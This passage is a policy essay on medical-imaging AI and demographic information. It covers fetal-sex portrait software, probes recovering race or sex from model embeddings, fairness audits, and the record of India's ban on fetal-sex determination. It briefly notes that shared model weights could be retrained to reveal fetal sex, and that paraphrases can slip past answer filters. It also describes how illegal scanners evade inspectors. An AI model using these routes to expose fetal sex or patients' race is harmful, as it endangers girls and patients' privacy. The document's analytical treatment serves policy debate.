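Secrecy also depends on how developers share their work. GHL has given its code and model weights to partner organisations so they can adapt the models to their own data. Sharing makes sense for a health project, but a partner with the weights and the original videos could train the same network to report a forbidden attribute.

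### Enhanced portraits of the fetus

India already allows one AI ultrasound product that works on a restricted part of the image. Vendors use AI to turn an ordinary three-dimensional scan into a photorealistic portrait, which they advertise as "8K", a term from high-resolution video. Parents share the portraits online. South First describes eyelashes, finger creases and the curve of the lips, but some of that detail may come from the software and not from the scan, because the software sharpens contours and fills gaps using what it has learned from thousands of other fetuses.

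The vendors limit the enhancement to the face, hands and upper body, and train the software to leave out the genital region. South First reports that the central authorities approved the products because of these safeguards. Zeeshan Ali says the practice is legal as long as the operator doesn't focus on the genitals during the scan.

The product is meant to enhance only approved parts of the body, so this restriction needs no detector to find and cover the genitals in every frame. But it limits only the portrait, and the operator can still see whatever the probe shows on the ordinary scan. The radiologists who work with Zeeshan Ali check by hand that no printed image given to a patient includes the genitals. The portrait software therefore adds little risk as long as it stays within its limits, but it does not stop an operator who wants to know the sex.

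A similar tool could also make the problem worse, because somebody could in principle retrain a program that sharpens blurred faces to sharpen the genitals. Such a program fills gaps with plausible detail, so it might also produce a convincing image of the wrong sex, and a family could act on it.

### Restricting what an AI tool may answer

Regulators treat diagnostic AI differently. Bharadwaj KSS founded Endimension Technology, whose software reads X-rays, CT and MRI scans. He told South First that the company had looked into ultrasound and that regulators answered clearly that it was "not allowed at all right now". The article cites no published rule, so it is hard to tell how formal the ban is or exactly what it covers.

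Bharadwaj argues for lifting the restriction because developers can filter what the device shows. A network trained on foreign scans may learn to recognise fetal sex, because some of those scans are labelled with it, but the developer decides which results the network gives. Similarly, doctors often see the sex and must not disclose it. Bharadwaj also makes a stronger claim about the network, that users "cannot extract something that it has not been designed to reveal".

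That reasonably describes a user who sees only a fixed list of results, such as head and thigh measurements. It is wrong for anyone who can access the embeddings, as the probes on Glocker's disease model showed. Tools that accept free text are harder to restrict than those that show a fixed list, because the developer has to anticipate every way of asking. For instance, a developer could block the sentences that researchers used to get patients' sex from CheXzero but miss a paraphrase.

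Filtering a chest X-ray model's answers can also fail to address the main worry about race, which is that it may influence the diagnosis. Developers can easily build a product that never displays a patient's race, but hiding race makes that influence no less likely and perhaps harder to notice.

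## The case for judging outcomes instead of encoding

A chest X-ray model harms Black patients if it misses more disease in them than in White patients, whether or not a probe can detect race in its embeddings. Encoding race makes neither group worse off if the model diagnoses both equally well. Supporters of judging outcomes conclude that regulators should measure who gets a wrong diagnosis and should not treat an encoded attribute as a defect in itself.

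Petersen and colleagues also think that some encoding is unavoidable, because a correct diagnosis is a clue to the patient's group wherever disease rates differ. They point out that these clues add up, so a model that correctly reports 14 conditions reveals more than a model that reports one. They accept that a model which encodes race could use it to discriminate, so they recommend testing its performance thoroughly in every group. Where the model performs poorly for a group, they say developers should collect more data from that group, rebalance the training set and look for biased labels.

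### Fairness without invariance

An encoder is invariant if its embeddings follow the same distribution in every group, so that no probe can tell the groups apart. Petersen's team argues that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be fair.

Some diseases look different in women and men. An enlarged heart is one example, because healthy hearts differ in size between the sexes. Suppose a healthy heart is 12 cm wide in women and 14 cm in men, and disease adds 2 cm. A width of 14 cm would then be a sign of disease in a woman but normal in a man. A model that had only the width would either miss the sick women or flag the healthy men. A model that also used the size and shape of the chest could get both right, but these reveal a good deal about the patient's sex.

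Breast tissue can also obscure part of an X-ray, which may make the same disease harder to see in a woman. Petersen and colleagues say a model should be less confident in such cases, but it can't be if it has to produce the same range of scores for both sexes.

Invariance can even force a model to treat similar patients differently. Suppose three men have a disease at severity 1, 2 and 3, and three women have it at severity 2, 3 and 4. To make the two sets of embeddings match, the encoder can give the man at severity 1 the same embedding as the woman at severity 2, and so on up the scale. The man and woman at severity 2 then get different embeddings, and the woman's disease looks milder than it is. The encoder could instead pair patients of equal severity where possible, but then the man at severity 1 would share an embedding with the woman at severity 4. Matching the groups separately within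 each diagnosis doesn't help, because all six patients have the same diagnosis.

Many people who worry about encoding want the diagnosis to stay the same if the patient's sex changed and nothing else did. For an X-ray, it is hard to say what "nothing else" means, because sex affects torso shape, tissue distribution, organ size and how diseases appear. Changing all of these produces a typical X-ray of the other sex, which leads back to matching the groups. Changing only some of them requires a detailed causal account of the image, which researchers rarely have.

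Encoding sex or ethnicity might even be useful. A model that learns about these attributes on its own could represent only the aspects that matter for the disease, on a continuous scale. It might then work better for patients of mixed race, for example, than a model that sorts everyone into fixed categories. Petersen and colleagues call this a highly idealised view.

### Comparing 3,456 models

The most extensive evidence that encoding does matter comes from *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues posted online in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. The study used six collections with about 854,000 chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

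The team trained 3,456 models on the largest collection, from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of four tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points. The four tasks were detecting pleural effusion, detecting pneumothorax, detecting an enlarged heart and recognising an X-ray with no finding. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race combined.

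Yang's team measured unfairness as a gap in underdiagnosis, meaning how much more often a model misses disease in one group than in another. In the "no finding" task, a miss is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. The gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points. The team then used probes to measure how strongly each model encoded an attribute, and compared the result with the model's gap:

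| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap (R) |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

R² is the share of the variation in the gap that is associated with encoding, about two thirds in the first row and one third in the last. The table covers five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, so the relationship may be weaker in others.

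Five of the six training methods were meant to improve on ordinary training. Some gave more weight to underrepresented or badly served groups, and two trained the encoder against a rival network. On X-rays from the Boston hospital, several methods narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUROC. For instance, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest patients, and both kinds of method could close it.

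The fairer models had other faults. In the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis had larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely predicted risk matches the share of patients who have the condition. For age, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85.

A model's fairness in Boston also did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. For pleural effusion and age, the correlation between the fairness gaps in Boston and those in the other collections was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 pairings of disease and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one.

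A model can lose its fairness when it is used on images from elsewhere. One model trained on X-rays from Stanford had no significant gap there between women and men in how often it called sick patients healthy. When the researchers tested it on the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving the rate for women 3.2 points higher.

Yang and colleagues then considered a developer who has data from one hospital and must choose a model for use at others. They compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of new data, task and attribute. Picking the model whose embeddings revealed least about the attribute worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. The training method that gave the smallest gaps at new sites on average was one of the two that used a rival network.

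### Does encoding cause the gap?

Supporters of removal and supporters of judging outcomes can both cite this study. Models that encoded less demographic information were often fairer at new hospitals, but nobody would have known which models were fair there without testing them on local patients. The researchers suggest that removing demographic information may be the key to fairness that carries over to new hospitals, and they also call for continuous monitoring wherever a hospital uses a model. When they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration relied on developers' own assessments and did not require anyone to validate a model on outside data.

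The correlations don't show that encoding causes the gaps. The models also differed in other ways, such as how fast they learned and how strongly training penalised large weights. A setting that made a model fit its training data more closely could strengthen the encoding of age and widen the gap between age groups without the encoding causing the gap. The test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* gives better evidence because it deliberately varies the encoding. It rests on the premise that a difference between groups may be partly biological, so a gap alone is weak evidence of shortcut learning.

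Other studies have found performance gaps between subgroups that don't follow how strongly a model encodes an attribute. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) kept the RAD-DINO encoder fixed and trained add-on networks to detect eight findings. Networks that used only the encoder's early layers encoded race least, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 against about 0.95 for the late layers, but had the largest performance differences between subgroups. The study used a single collection and compared AUROCs, whereas Yang's team compared missed diagnoses, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

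Kim and colleagues removed race as well as heart failure and atrial fibrillation, two heart conditions correlated with race. The gap between racial groups widened from 0.071 to 0.079, apparently because the classifier lost useful evidence and its performance fell more for some groups than for others. By contrast, Askari and Golnari found that erasing demographic information narrowed some gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups.

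A proof in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why removing information about race from a model might work at one hospital and fail at another. It assumes that a well-trained model keeps only information that helps it predict the labels. If race doesn't help, the model has already discarded it. If race does help, removing it must reduce accuracy on new patients from the same population. Removing race information that the model still holds can therefore be harmless only if its future patients come from a different population than those it trained on.

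Such a difference could arise if doctors at the first hospital diagnosed one group by a different standard. A model would learn to use race to predict the doctors' labels, which would cause errors at a hospital with consistent standards. Removing race could then make the model fairer and more accurate. This fits the finding that less encoding tended to help at new sites.

But the assumption oversimplifies real encoders, which also carry information about race and sex that diagnosis hardly needs. Removing this information may do no harm, but it is also unlikely to make diagnosis fairer.

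### Telling shortcuts from biology

When a model gets worse after somebody removes age from its embeddings, there are two possible reasons. Glaucoma, an eye disease, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc at the back of the eye. The model may have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased. Or the removal may have destroyed real signs of glaucoma that resemble signs of age. *Shortcut or Overlap*, a study from November 2026, calls the first case a shortcut and the second an overlap, and tests for them as follows:

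1. Remove the directions in the embedding that correspond to age and sex, retrain the disease classifier and record how far its AUROC falls.
2. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Among these pairs, age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis.
3. Repeat the removal and retraining on the paired patients. If the model was using a shortcut, the fall should disappear, and if there is an overlap, it should remain.
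4. Subtract the fall that results from the same procedure with ages and sexes shuffled between patients, because removing any direction can cost a little accuracy. Average the result over 20 different pairings.

The study applied this to three models for retinal photographs and three for chest X-rays, each with two sets of disease labels. Before pairing, removing age and sex lowered the AUROC in all 12 cases, by as much as 0.09. After pairing, no drop exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test can reliably detect, so a shortcut is the best explanation in every case.

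Pairing by age alone left a small but consistent fall for enlarged hearts in all three X-ray models, but the fall disappeared when the pairs also matched on sex. An auditor who considered only age would have mistaken a shortcut based on sex for biology. The largest falls came from a retinal collection with only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well.

The test detected an overlap that the study created by shifting the embeddings of patients with enlarged hearts so that they looked older. Removal still clearly lowered performance after pairing. But the test could have missed real overlaps of modest size. In a similar experiment on retinal images, removal lowered the AUROC by 0.125 among all patients but by only 0.007 among the pairs, because the classifier could rebuild much of the lost signal from related features.

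These results are evidence against the hope that models pick up only the medically relevant aspects of sex and age, and against using encoding as a measure of harm. In the small retinal collection, 34% of the variation in age could be predicted from the general-purpose encoder DINOv2, compared with 65% from RETFound. Yet removing age and sex lowered AUROC more for DINOv2 (by 0.090) than for RETFound (by 0.057).

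A shortcut in this sense isn't always unfair. Glaucoma is more common in older people, and a doctor would take a patient's age into account. But in the small collection, the healthy people were younger than the patients, so a classifier could learn a link between age and glaucoma that doesn't hold to the same degree elsewhere. Whether this harms anyone depends on whom the model diagnoses, and an audit of outcomes can measure any harm.

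But the audit has to look beyond overall accuracy. Further training RETFound on the small collection left its AUROC almost unchanged, but among people without glaucoma, the correlation between age and the model's glaucoma score rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Healthy older people would presumably get more false alarms as a result.

### An audit needs the attribute

An auditor has to know each patient's group to compare error rates between groups. Only two of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used, those from Boston and Stanford, record race. Race therefore figures in only eight of the 42 combinations they used to compare models at new sites. All eight are at Stanford, so their evidence on fairness between racial groups at new hospitals comes from one hospital.

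A hospital without race records could estimate each patient's race with a probe. But a strict use-ban would forbid that inference, and the probe's mistakes would hide part of any gap in the model's error rates between groups. Suppose a model misses disease in 30% of Black patients and 20% of White patients, the groups are equally large, and the probe classifies 80% of each correctly. If the probe's mistakes are independent of the model's, the auditor will measure miss rates of 28% and 22%, a gap of six points instead of ten.

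A hospital can remove race from embeddings and still check for unequal diagnosis, as long as it keeps patients' race in a separate record. Deleting race from the records as well would leave any unequal diagnosis in place and make it harder to find.

Even with complete records, auditors can reach different verdicts depending on what they measure. Kim and colleagues found an average gap of 0.069 between racial groups, but they compared the best and worst group separately for each finding, so the figure includes chance variation in small groups. Averaged over all findings, the groups' AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. But they also found that the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged differed by 0.14 to 0.17 between groups, for both age and race. A regulator would have to decide which of these figures matters and how large a gap to allow.

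The "outcomes" in these studies also don't directly measure what happens to patients. Many of the disease labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports. If the radiologists overlook a disease more often in women, a model that copies them will appear equally accurate for both sexes. Yang and colleagues caution that deploying a fair model may not lead to equal health.

### When the correct answer is the harm

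Comparing error rates makes sense when the concern is unequal diagnosis, but not when it is disclosure of fetal sex. A program that identified the sex of every fetus correctly would make no errors and show no gap between girls and boys, so it would pass the audit. The harm comes from revealing the correct answer, and a single disclosure can be enough to cause it. Similarly, if someone who receives shared embeddings uses them to work out a patient's race, that patient has lost some privacy even if every diagnosis is right.

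A regulator could instead monitor the sex ratio at birth, but this would rarely expose an individual clinic. Suppose a clinic sees 500 pregnancies in a year, which would normally produce about 256 boys and 244 girls. If ten families abort a girl after an illegal scan, the share of boys rises from 51.2% to 52.2%. Chance typically moves the figure by more than two points from year to year. The regulator would also be counting births after the abortions had already happened.

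Supporters of judging outcomes can reply that disclosing fetal sex leads to abortion only where families prefer sons to daughters. On this view the remedy is to reduce that preference, and the usual example is South Korea, where it weakened. The reply fits the rest of their position because it addresses the cause of the harm and leaves the technology alone. But social change can take decades, and until then a clinic that discloses fetal sex can continue to do harm.

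## What bans on fetal sex determination achieved and cost

India has banned clinics nationwide from revealing fetal sex since 1996. Its courts recorded 617 convictions in the first 25 years, according to *Empowerment of Women Through Education* (2021), a report to parliament by the Committee on Empowerment of Women. The government sent the finding to state police chiefs the following month in an advisory, *Fifth Report of Parliamentary Committee on Empowerment of Women* (2022).

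The committee set the 617 convictions against 3,158 court cases, but the resulting 20% is almost certainly not the conviction rate, because many of those cases were still pending. Pandit (2021), in *Just 617 convictions in 25 yrs under PNDT Act*, describes 3,158 as the number of cases still ongoing in December 2020. An earlier answer to parliament, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Sex Determination Tests* (2020), supports that reading. It reports that the authorities had filed 4,641 cases by March 2020, of which 3,107, about two thirds, were still pending. Courts had disposed of the other 1,534, with 607 convictions, a rate of about 40%.

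The larger weakness is the small number of cases, an average of roughly 190 a year nationwide, with none in 18 states and territories. Deccan Herald's *States yet to fully enact 1994 Act banning foetus sex determination* reports that the committee also found that the national inspection body monitored the law inadequately and that many states had no online system for registrations and records. Convictions have since become more frequent. ThePrint's *Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act* reports that the total rose from 271 in 2015 to 713 in 2023, or about 55 a year.

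### The price of a test and the price of being caught

These figures allow a rough estimate of p, the chance that one illegal scan leads to a conviction. India has about 23 million births a year. The latest official ratio is 918 newborn girls for every 1,000 boys, and about 950 would be normal, so some 380,000 girls a year are missing. Each missing girl implies at least one scan, and because about half of all scans show a boy, the number of illegal scans is probably closer to 770,000. With 55 convictions a year, p is about one in 14,000.

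For a doctor who earned 10,000 rupees from each scan, obeying the law would then make financial sense only if the doctor expected a conviction to cost about 140 million rupees. The maximum fine for a first offence is 10,000 rupees. Varsha Deshpande, a lawyer who investigates illegal clinics, told Mishra and Jain that tests cost between 10,000 and 250,000 rupees, so a single fee can be up to 25 times the fine.

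A prison sentence of up to three years on a first conviction is a more serious threat, as is losing a medical licence. But by March 2020 the authorities had suspended only 142 licences, fewer than one for every four convictions, though some of the people convicted were presumably not doctors.

The estimate of p makes illegal scanning look safer than it is. A doctor who performs 1,000 illegal scans has a cumulative conviction risk of about 7%, and an arrest or the seizure of a machine does harm even without a conviction. However, some convictions are for faulty records or unregistered machines, so the risk of conviction for the scan itself is lower than one in 14,000.

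Offenders avoid detection in two main ways. In registered clinics, some doctors reveal the sex through an innocent-looking remark or mark that the family understands, and the paperwork for the scan can be perfect. Other operators take a portable scanner to a vehicle or temporary room and leave before anyone can inspect it. In one case Mishra and Jain describe, a radiologist ran a registered centre in Jaipur and used a second-hand machine for illegal scans elsewhere. The cheapest machines cost about 200,000 rupees, and an operator can recover that from 20 tests at the lowest price. In the Press Information Bureau's *Union Health Minister Shri J P Nadda convenes 31st Meeting* (2025), India's health minister named portable devices and online advertisements as new challenges.

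Some illegal fetal sex tests are worthless because agents have shown families recorded videos of other fetuses instead of performing a scan. Customers who have broken the law themselves have difficulty complaining about the fraud.

Decoy operations catch offenders, and Delhi pays a pregnant woman up to 150,000 rupees for acting as a decoy. But women who had done this elsewhere told Mishra and Jain that people linked to the accused were still calling them years later to press them to withdraw their complaints.

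### India's sex ratios before and after the ban

India's official statistics include two measures of the sex ratio among children. The child sex ratio, from the census, covers children aged 0 to 6. The sex ratio at birth covers newborns, and its main source is the Sample Registration System, a continuous official count of births and deaths in sample areas. The Supreme Court of India's *Dr. Ramesh versus State of Maharashtra & Anr* (2026) sets out both series.

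| Measure | Period | Girls per 1,000 boys | Boys per 100 girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sex ratio | 1991 | 945 | 105.8 |
| Child sex ratio | 2001 | 927 | 107.9 |
| Child sex ratio | 2011, provisional | 914 | 109.4 |
| Child sex ratio | 2011, final | 919 | 108.8 |
| Sex ratio at birth | 2015–17 | 896 | 111.6 |
| Sex ratio at birth | 2018–20 | 907 | 110.3 |
| Sex ratio at birth | 2022–24 | 918 | 108.9 |

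The parliamentary committee gives 918 for 2011, apparently because of rounding. The two measures can't be treated as a single series, because the child sex ratio also depends on how many girls and boys die in their first years. The latest figure of 918 therefore does not show that the situation is the same as in 2011.

The ratio at birth is higher in other official sources. A national household survey found 929 for the five years before 2019–21, while the sample system gave 913 for 2019–21. A ministry official told the committee that the ratio in health facilities' records rose from 918 to 937 by 2021. Facility records miss births at home and the survey depends on what mothers report, so the differences aren't surprising.

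The recent rise was steeper in towns. Between 2015–17 and 2022–24, the sex ratio at birth rose from 890 to 928 in urban areas and from 898 to 914 in rural areas. Urban families generally live closer to a scanner and have more money for an illegal test, so lack of access alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement. Either enforcement improved more in towns, or fewer urban families wanted the test.

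India's legislature last rewrote the Act in 2003, long before the ratio rose, so the wording of the law can't explain the rise. Convictions increased over the same years, but so did public spending on the Beti Bachao Beti Padhao ("save the daughter, educate the daughter") campaign, which began in January 2015. The Supreme Court of India also lists cash payments and savings schemes for girls in many states. National totals can't separate the effects of these policies.

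Maharashtra has had a ban since 1988, longer than any other state, and the activist Sabu George told Mishra and Jain that it is among the stricter states on machine sales. Yet NDTV reports that its sex ratio at birth for 2022–24 was 899 girls per 1,000 boys, up from 876 but among the five lowest in the country. The ratio was lower in urban areas (885) than in rural areas (910), the reverse of the national pattern.

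### Why a falling ratio doesn't prove that the ban failed

To measure the effect of the national ban, we have to compare the child sex ratio with what it would have been without the law. The ratio fell by 18 points in the decade when the ban began and kept falling in the next, but two trends were pushing it down at the time. Phutke, Laux and colleagues (2018), in *Ultrasound in rural India*, say the ban had little effect on ratios at birth, largely because the ratios hardly improved. That reasoning doesn't account for how far they might have fallen without the ban.

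One was the spread of ultrasound. The other was smaller families. About 48.8% of births are girls, so the chance that a couple has no son after n births is

0.488ⁿ

The chance of having no sons is 6% for couples with four children, 12% with three and 24% with two. Couples who insist on a son are therefore four times as likely to reach their planned family size without one if they want two children rather than four. Indian women had an average of about 3.6 children in 1991 and 2.4 in 2011. In *Fertility Decline and Missing Women* (2017), the economist Seema Jayachandran estimated that the wish for smaller families explains between a third and a half of the recent worsening in India's sex ratio. A ban could therefore prevent many abortions even as the sex ratio continued to worsen.

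Arindam Nandi and Anil Deolalikar tried to measure the missing comparison in *Does a legal ban on sex-selective abortions improve child sex ratios?*, published in 2013. Because Maharashtra already had its own ban, the national law changed the rules in other states and left Maharashtra's much as they were. The two economists compared how child sex ratios in villages and towns changed between the censuses of 1991 and 2001 in places that gained a ban and in places that already had one. This method is called difference-in-differences:

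effect = change where the law was new − change where it was not

Maharashtra's child sex ratio fell by 33 points, from 946 to 913 girls per 1,000 boys, while the national ratio fell by 18. If the ratio elsewhere would have fallen as much as Maharashtra's without the Act, the Act prevented a drop of about 15 points (33 − 18). Using more detailed data, Nandi and Deolalikar concluded that the ratio would have fallen by a further 13 to 20 points without the Act.

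The ratio in 2001 was 23 points below the normal level of about 950. If it would have been another 13 to 20 points lower without the Act, the shortfall would have been 36 to 43 points, and the Act prevented between a third and a half of it.

The estimate rests on the strong assumption that, without the national Act, ratios in Maharashtra and elsewhere would have moved in parallel. Maharashtra is richer and more urban than most of India. If ultrasound spread faster there in the 1990s, its ratio would have fallen faster, and the method would wrongly credit the difference to the Act. Having only one comparison state and two censuses makes it hard to check whether the trends were parallel before the Act. The estimate also understates the Act's effect in one respect, because about a third of the children counted in 2001 were born too early for the Act to have affected them.

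The result is also puzzling, because the government said offenders were going unpunished in those years. A law can still work without convictions if most doctors are unwilling to break it. Ordinary clinics could no longer offer the test openly, so families had to find a willing doctor and pay more. This explanation is plausible, but Nandi and Deolalikar's data can't confirm it.

Later research gives some indirect support. *Unwanted daughters*, a 2022 paper by Garima Rastogi and Anisha Sharma, used the same difference in timing and found that the ban increased the number of girls born but also widened the education gap between girls and boys. Girls born in states affected by the ban became 2.3 percentage points less likely to finish tenth grade, relative to boys, and 3.5 points less likely to finish twelfth. The effects were concentrated in households that weren't wealthy, which Rastogi and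 Sharma attribute to richer families' ability to evade the ban.

The same concern has come up in the 2026 debate. Vajiram & Ravi's *PCPNDT Act Reform*, an exam-prep summary of an article in The Hindu, says that families that had a firstborn girl and couldn't use sex selection had more children in the hope of a son. It also reports 25% higher child mortality among firstborn girls than firstborn boys, without naming the study. SuperKalam (2026) adds that these effects were stronger in poor rural households that couldn't afford an illegal test.

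If these findings are right, the ban changed behaviour, because a law that everyone evaded could not have produced them. Counting births would also overstate the benefit to girls, since some girls born because of the ban grew up in families that had not wanted them and spent less on them.

### South Korea and China

South Korea forbade doctors to reveal fetal sex in 1987, and China's health ministry issued a similar ban in 1989. China's legislature put the rule into a law on maternal and infant health in 1994 and repeated it in its 2001 family planning law, which also forbade sex-selective abortion. The figures below for both countries come from their national statistics offices.

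| Country | Year | Boys per 100 girls at birth | Girls per 1,000 boys at birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1990 | 116.5 | 858 |
| South Korea | 2007 | 106.2 | 942 |
| South Korea | 2023 | 105.1 | 951 |
| China | 1982 | 108.5 | 922 |
| China | 2004 | 121.2 | 825 |
| China | 2020 | 111.3 | 898 |
| India | 2022–24 | 108.9 | 918 |

The imbalance grew after the ban in both South Korea and China. South Korea had about 109 boys per 100 girls in 1987, and the ratio peaked three years later. China's ratio kept rising for 15 years after the first prohibition. Neither ban was enough by itself, but as in India, the ratios might have become worse without one.

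The case for enforcement is strongest in South Korea. The government raised the penalties for doctors in the mid-1990s, and the sex ratio at birth fell from about 115 boys per 100 girls in 1994 to 108 in 1997. But it did not reach the normal range for another decade, and by then far fewer parents wanted a son badly enough to act on it. Woojin Chung and Monica Das Gupta's *The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea* (2007) reports that, in national surveys, the share of married women who said they must have a son fell from 48% in 1985 to 17% in 2003. It attributes only about a quarter of the decline in son preference between 1991 and 2003 to more women being educated or living in cities, and the rest to a change of attitude across society, including among women with little education.

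Survey answers may partly reflect what women feel they ought to say. The ban may also have helped change attitudes by marking sex selection as shameful. But falling son preference, unlike enforcement, explains why South Korea's sex ratio stayed normal in later years even though prosecutors had stopped bringing cases.

South Korea is also evidence that small families skew the sex ratio at birth only when parents insist on a son. The average number of children per woman fell from about 1.6 in 1990 to 0.7 in 2023, while the ratio returned to normal.

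China limited family size by law, which made the pressure much stronger. In a 2011 article in *Demography*, Hongbin Li, Junjian Yi and Junsen Zhang compared Han Chinese with ethnic minorities, whom the one-child policy treated more leniently. They attributed more than half of the increase in the sex ratio in the 1990s and early 2000s to the policy. In *Prenatal Sex Selection and Missing Girls in China* (2013), Yuyu Chen, Hongbin Li and Lingsheng Meng studied the arrival of ultrasound county by county and attributed 40 to 50% of the increase to local access to the machines. The two shares overlap because a family needs both a reason to select and a way to do it.

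China's sex ratio at birth has fallen since 2004. During that time, the government campaigned on the value of girls, pursued illegal clinics and relaxed birth limits, while millions of families moved to cities. No study has cleanly separated the effects of these changes. Despite its extensive control over clinics and pregnancies, the state failed for years to suppress fetal sex testing, while its own birth policy increased demand for it.

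### South Korea's Constitutional Court strikes down the ban

South Korea's ban ended in two steps. In 2008 the Constitutional Court ruled that forbidding disclosure throughout pregnancy was incompatible with the constitution. The legislature then allowed doctors to reveal the sex from the 32nd week, when abortion was very unlikely. On 28 February 2024 the court struck down the remaining restriction by six votes to three, with immediate effect.

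The majority accepted that protecting fetuses from sex-selective abortion was a legitimate aim. But son preference had declined sharply and the sex ratio at birth was within the natural range, so the judges no longer saw a link between learning the sex and having an abortion. They held that parents have a constitutional right to information about their fetus, and that most want to know the sex out of curiosity or to prepare for the child. The majority argued that if the state wants to prevent abortions, it should regulate abortion rather than the earlier step of telling parents the sex. Prosecutors had brought no case under the provision in ten years, which the judges took as a sign that it had lost its effect.

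The three dissenting judges agreed that the restriction went too far. But they thought some risk of sex-selective abortion remained, so they would have let the legislature choose an earlier week for disclosure.

The majority's argument about abortion is persuasive where it is possible to prove why a woman ended a pregnancy. Phutke and colleagues point out that proving this is very hard. Indian law permits abortion on several grounds, and a couple can cite one of them while acting for another reason. This gave India a practical reason to police the scan instead. South Korea could drop the indirect rule because few parents there were still selecting for sex, which is not yet true of India.

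The Supreme Court of India reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026, when it let a doctor's prosecution over scan records go ahead. The court acknowledged that the sex ratio at birth had risen every year since 2015–17 but stressed that the ratio was still below about 950. It wrote that the data "does not support complacency" and that strict enforcement had to continue until attitudes changed. Still, both courts treat the ban as justified by son preference, and on that reasoning India's ban should also end one day.

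### Lost access to ultrasound

Parliament meant to keep ultrasound available for medicine, but the rules on machines and operators have made it scarce in the countryside. Phutke and colleagues, most of them doctors connected with a rural health programme in the state of Chhattisgarh, describe how this happens. The rules allow scans only by radiologists and by obstetricians who have taken a six-month course. Public hospitals smaller than the district hospital usually have no radiologist, and rural obstetricians can rarely leave work for six months, so many village clinics cannot legally keep a machine.

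Clinics also use ultrasound scanners outside pregnancy care, to find blood clots in the leg, assess a failing heart, check accident victims for internal bleeding, or guide a needle to drain fluid from the chest. A clinic without a scanner sends these patients to a distant city for an ultrasound or a more expensive CT scan, and some never go. Phutke and colleagues compare the effect to a "poverty tax".

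They also say that nobody has studied the effect extensively, so there is no figure for how many patients the rules have harmed. Rural India would be short of radiologists under any law, but the Act also prevents other health workers from filling the gap. Short courses have worked elsewhere. Staff at a refugee camp in Tanzania used ultrasound regularly after four days of training. In Tamil Nadu, where specialists in Chennai support local clinics remotely, more than 250 medical officers at over 125 health centres have learned basic obstetric scanning. A state can therefore improve access under the present Act by organising training and support.

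In 2010, officials in Kolhapur district, Maharashtra, tried to make wider use of ultrasound safer by recording every scan. They attached external hard drives, called silent observers, to all registered machines, at 395,000 rupees each. The sex ratio at birth did not change. Operators could easily detach the drives and could leave out important details. The trial was too short to show whether recording can work, and Phutke and colleagues argue that modern machines with built-in storage would be harder to tamper with.

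### Prosecutions over paperwork

India's ban also burdens honest doctors with paperwork. They must complete a record called Form F for each scan. It has 27 numbered items, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that all of its contents are mandatory. Doctors must record how many sons and daughters the patient already has, and the patient must sign a declaration that she does not want to know the fetus's sex.

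In the case the court decided in June 2026, officials in Maharashtra had suspended the doctor's scanning centre and seized the machine in March 2016. The doctor later got the machine and registration back, but the criminal case was still awaiting trial ten years after the seizure. An eventual acquittal would not undo that delay. The record alone does not show whether the doctor is guilty.

There is no official count of prosecutions that concern only records. The health ministry counted 238 cases of disclosing fetal sex in the three years to March 2020. If total filings continued at their long-run average of about 190 a year, about two fifths of cases were for disclosure and the rest were for other offences, such as unregistered machines, advertising and faulty records. In Maharashtra, the local branch of a national medical body objected to a plan to prosecute repeat offenders under a law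 against organised crime, arguing that some cases rest on lapses in documentation.

Without the rule on records, inspectors would depend almost entirely on decoys. A rule that distinguished a missing telephone number from a missing medical reason would spare some honest doctors and still leave inspectors with written evidence. So far, though, the court has treated every missing item alike.

### Handheld scanners and cancer

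The Hindu's June 2026 article argues that the Act now obstructs early cancer detection. In its opening case, as retold by Vajiram & Ravi, a 45-year-old woman in rural Assam noticed a lump in her breast but would not travel two hours to a cancer hospital. By the time she went, the cancer was advanced, and she died six months later. A health worker with a handheld scanner might have found it at a community camp, but the Act requires a machine to stay at its registered location.

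The article proposes two amendments. The first would legalise community scanning with high-frequency probes that can't show fetal sex because body tissue absorbs their sound before it gets deep enough. The second would allow AI systems whose design prevents sex determination whatever the operator intends. In a pilot study the article cites, people with minimal training scanned women with a portable device, and software flagged every confirmed cancer. The summary does not give the number of women or the rate of false alarms.

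The first proposal requires much less trust than the second. Even an adversarial user can't get fetal sex from a probe that can't image a fetus, whereas a software restriction has to withstand attempts to get around it. There are also precedents. Phutke and colleagues report that India has already exempted ophthalmologists, probably because their probes cannot show fetal sex, and that courts have granted exemptions to cardiologists and anaesthetists who petitioned for them.

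The exemption would have to cover the whole device, not just the probe, because some handheld scanners combine a shallow and a deep probe or connect to a phone that accepts either. An inspector at a village camp would need a way to tell which devices are exempt. A manufacturer could address this by selling a scanner that physically cannot take a deep probe.

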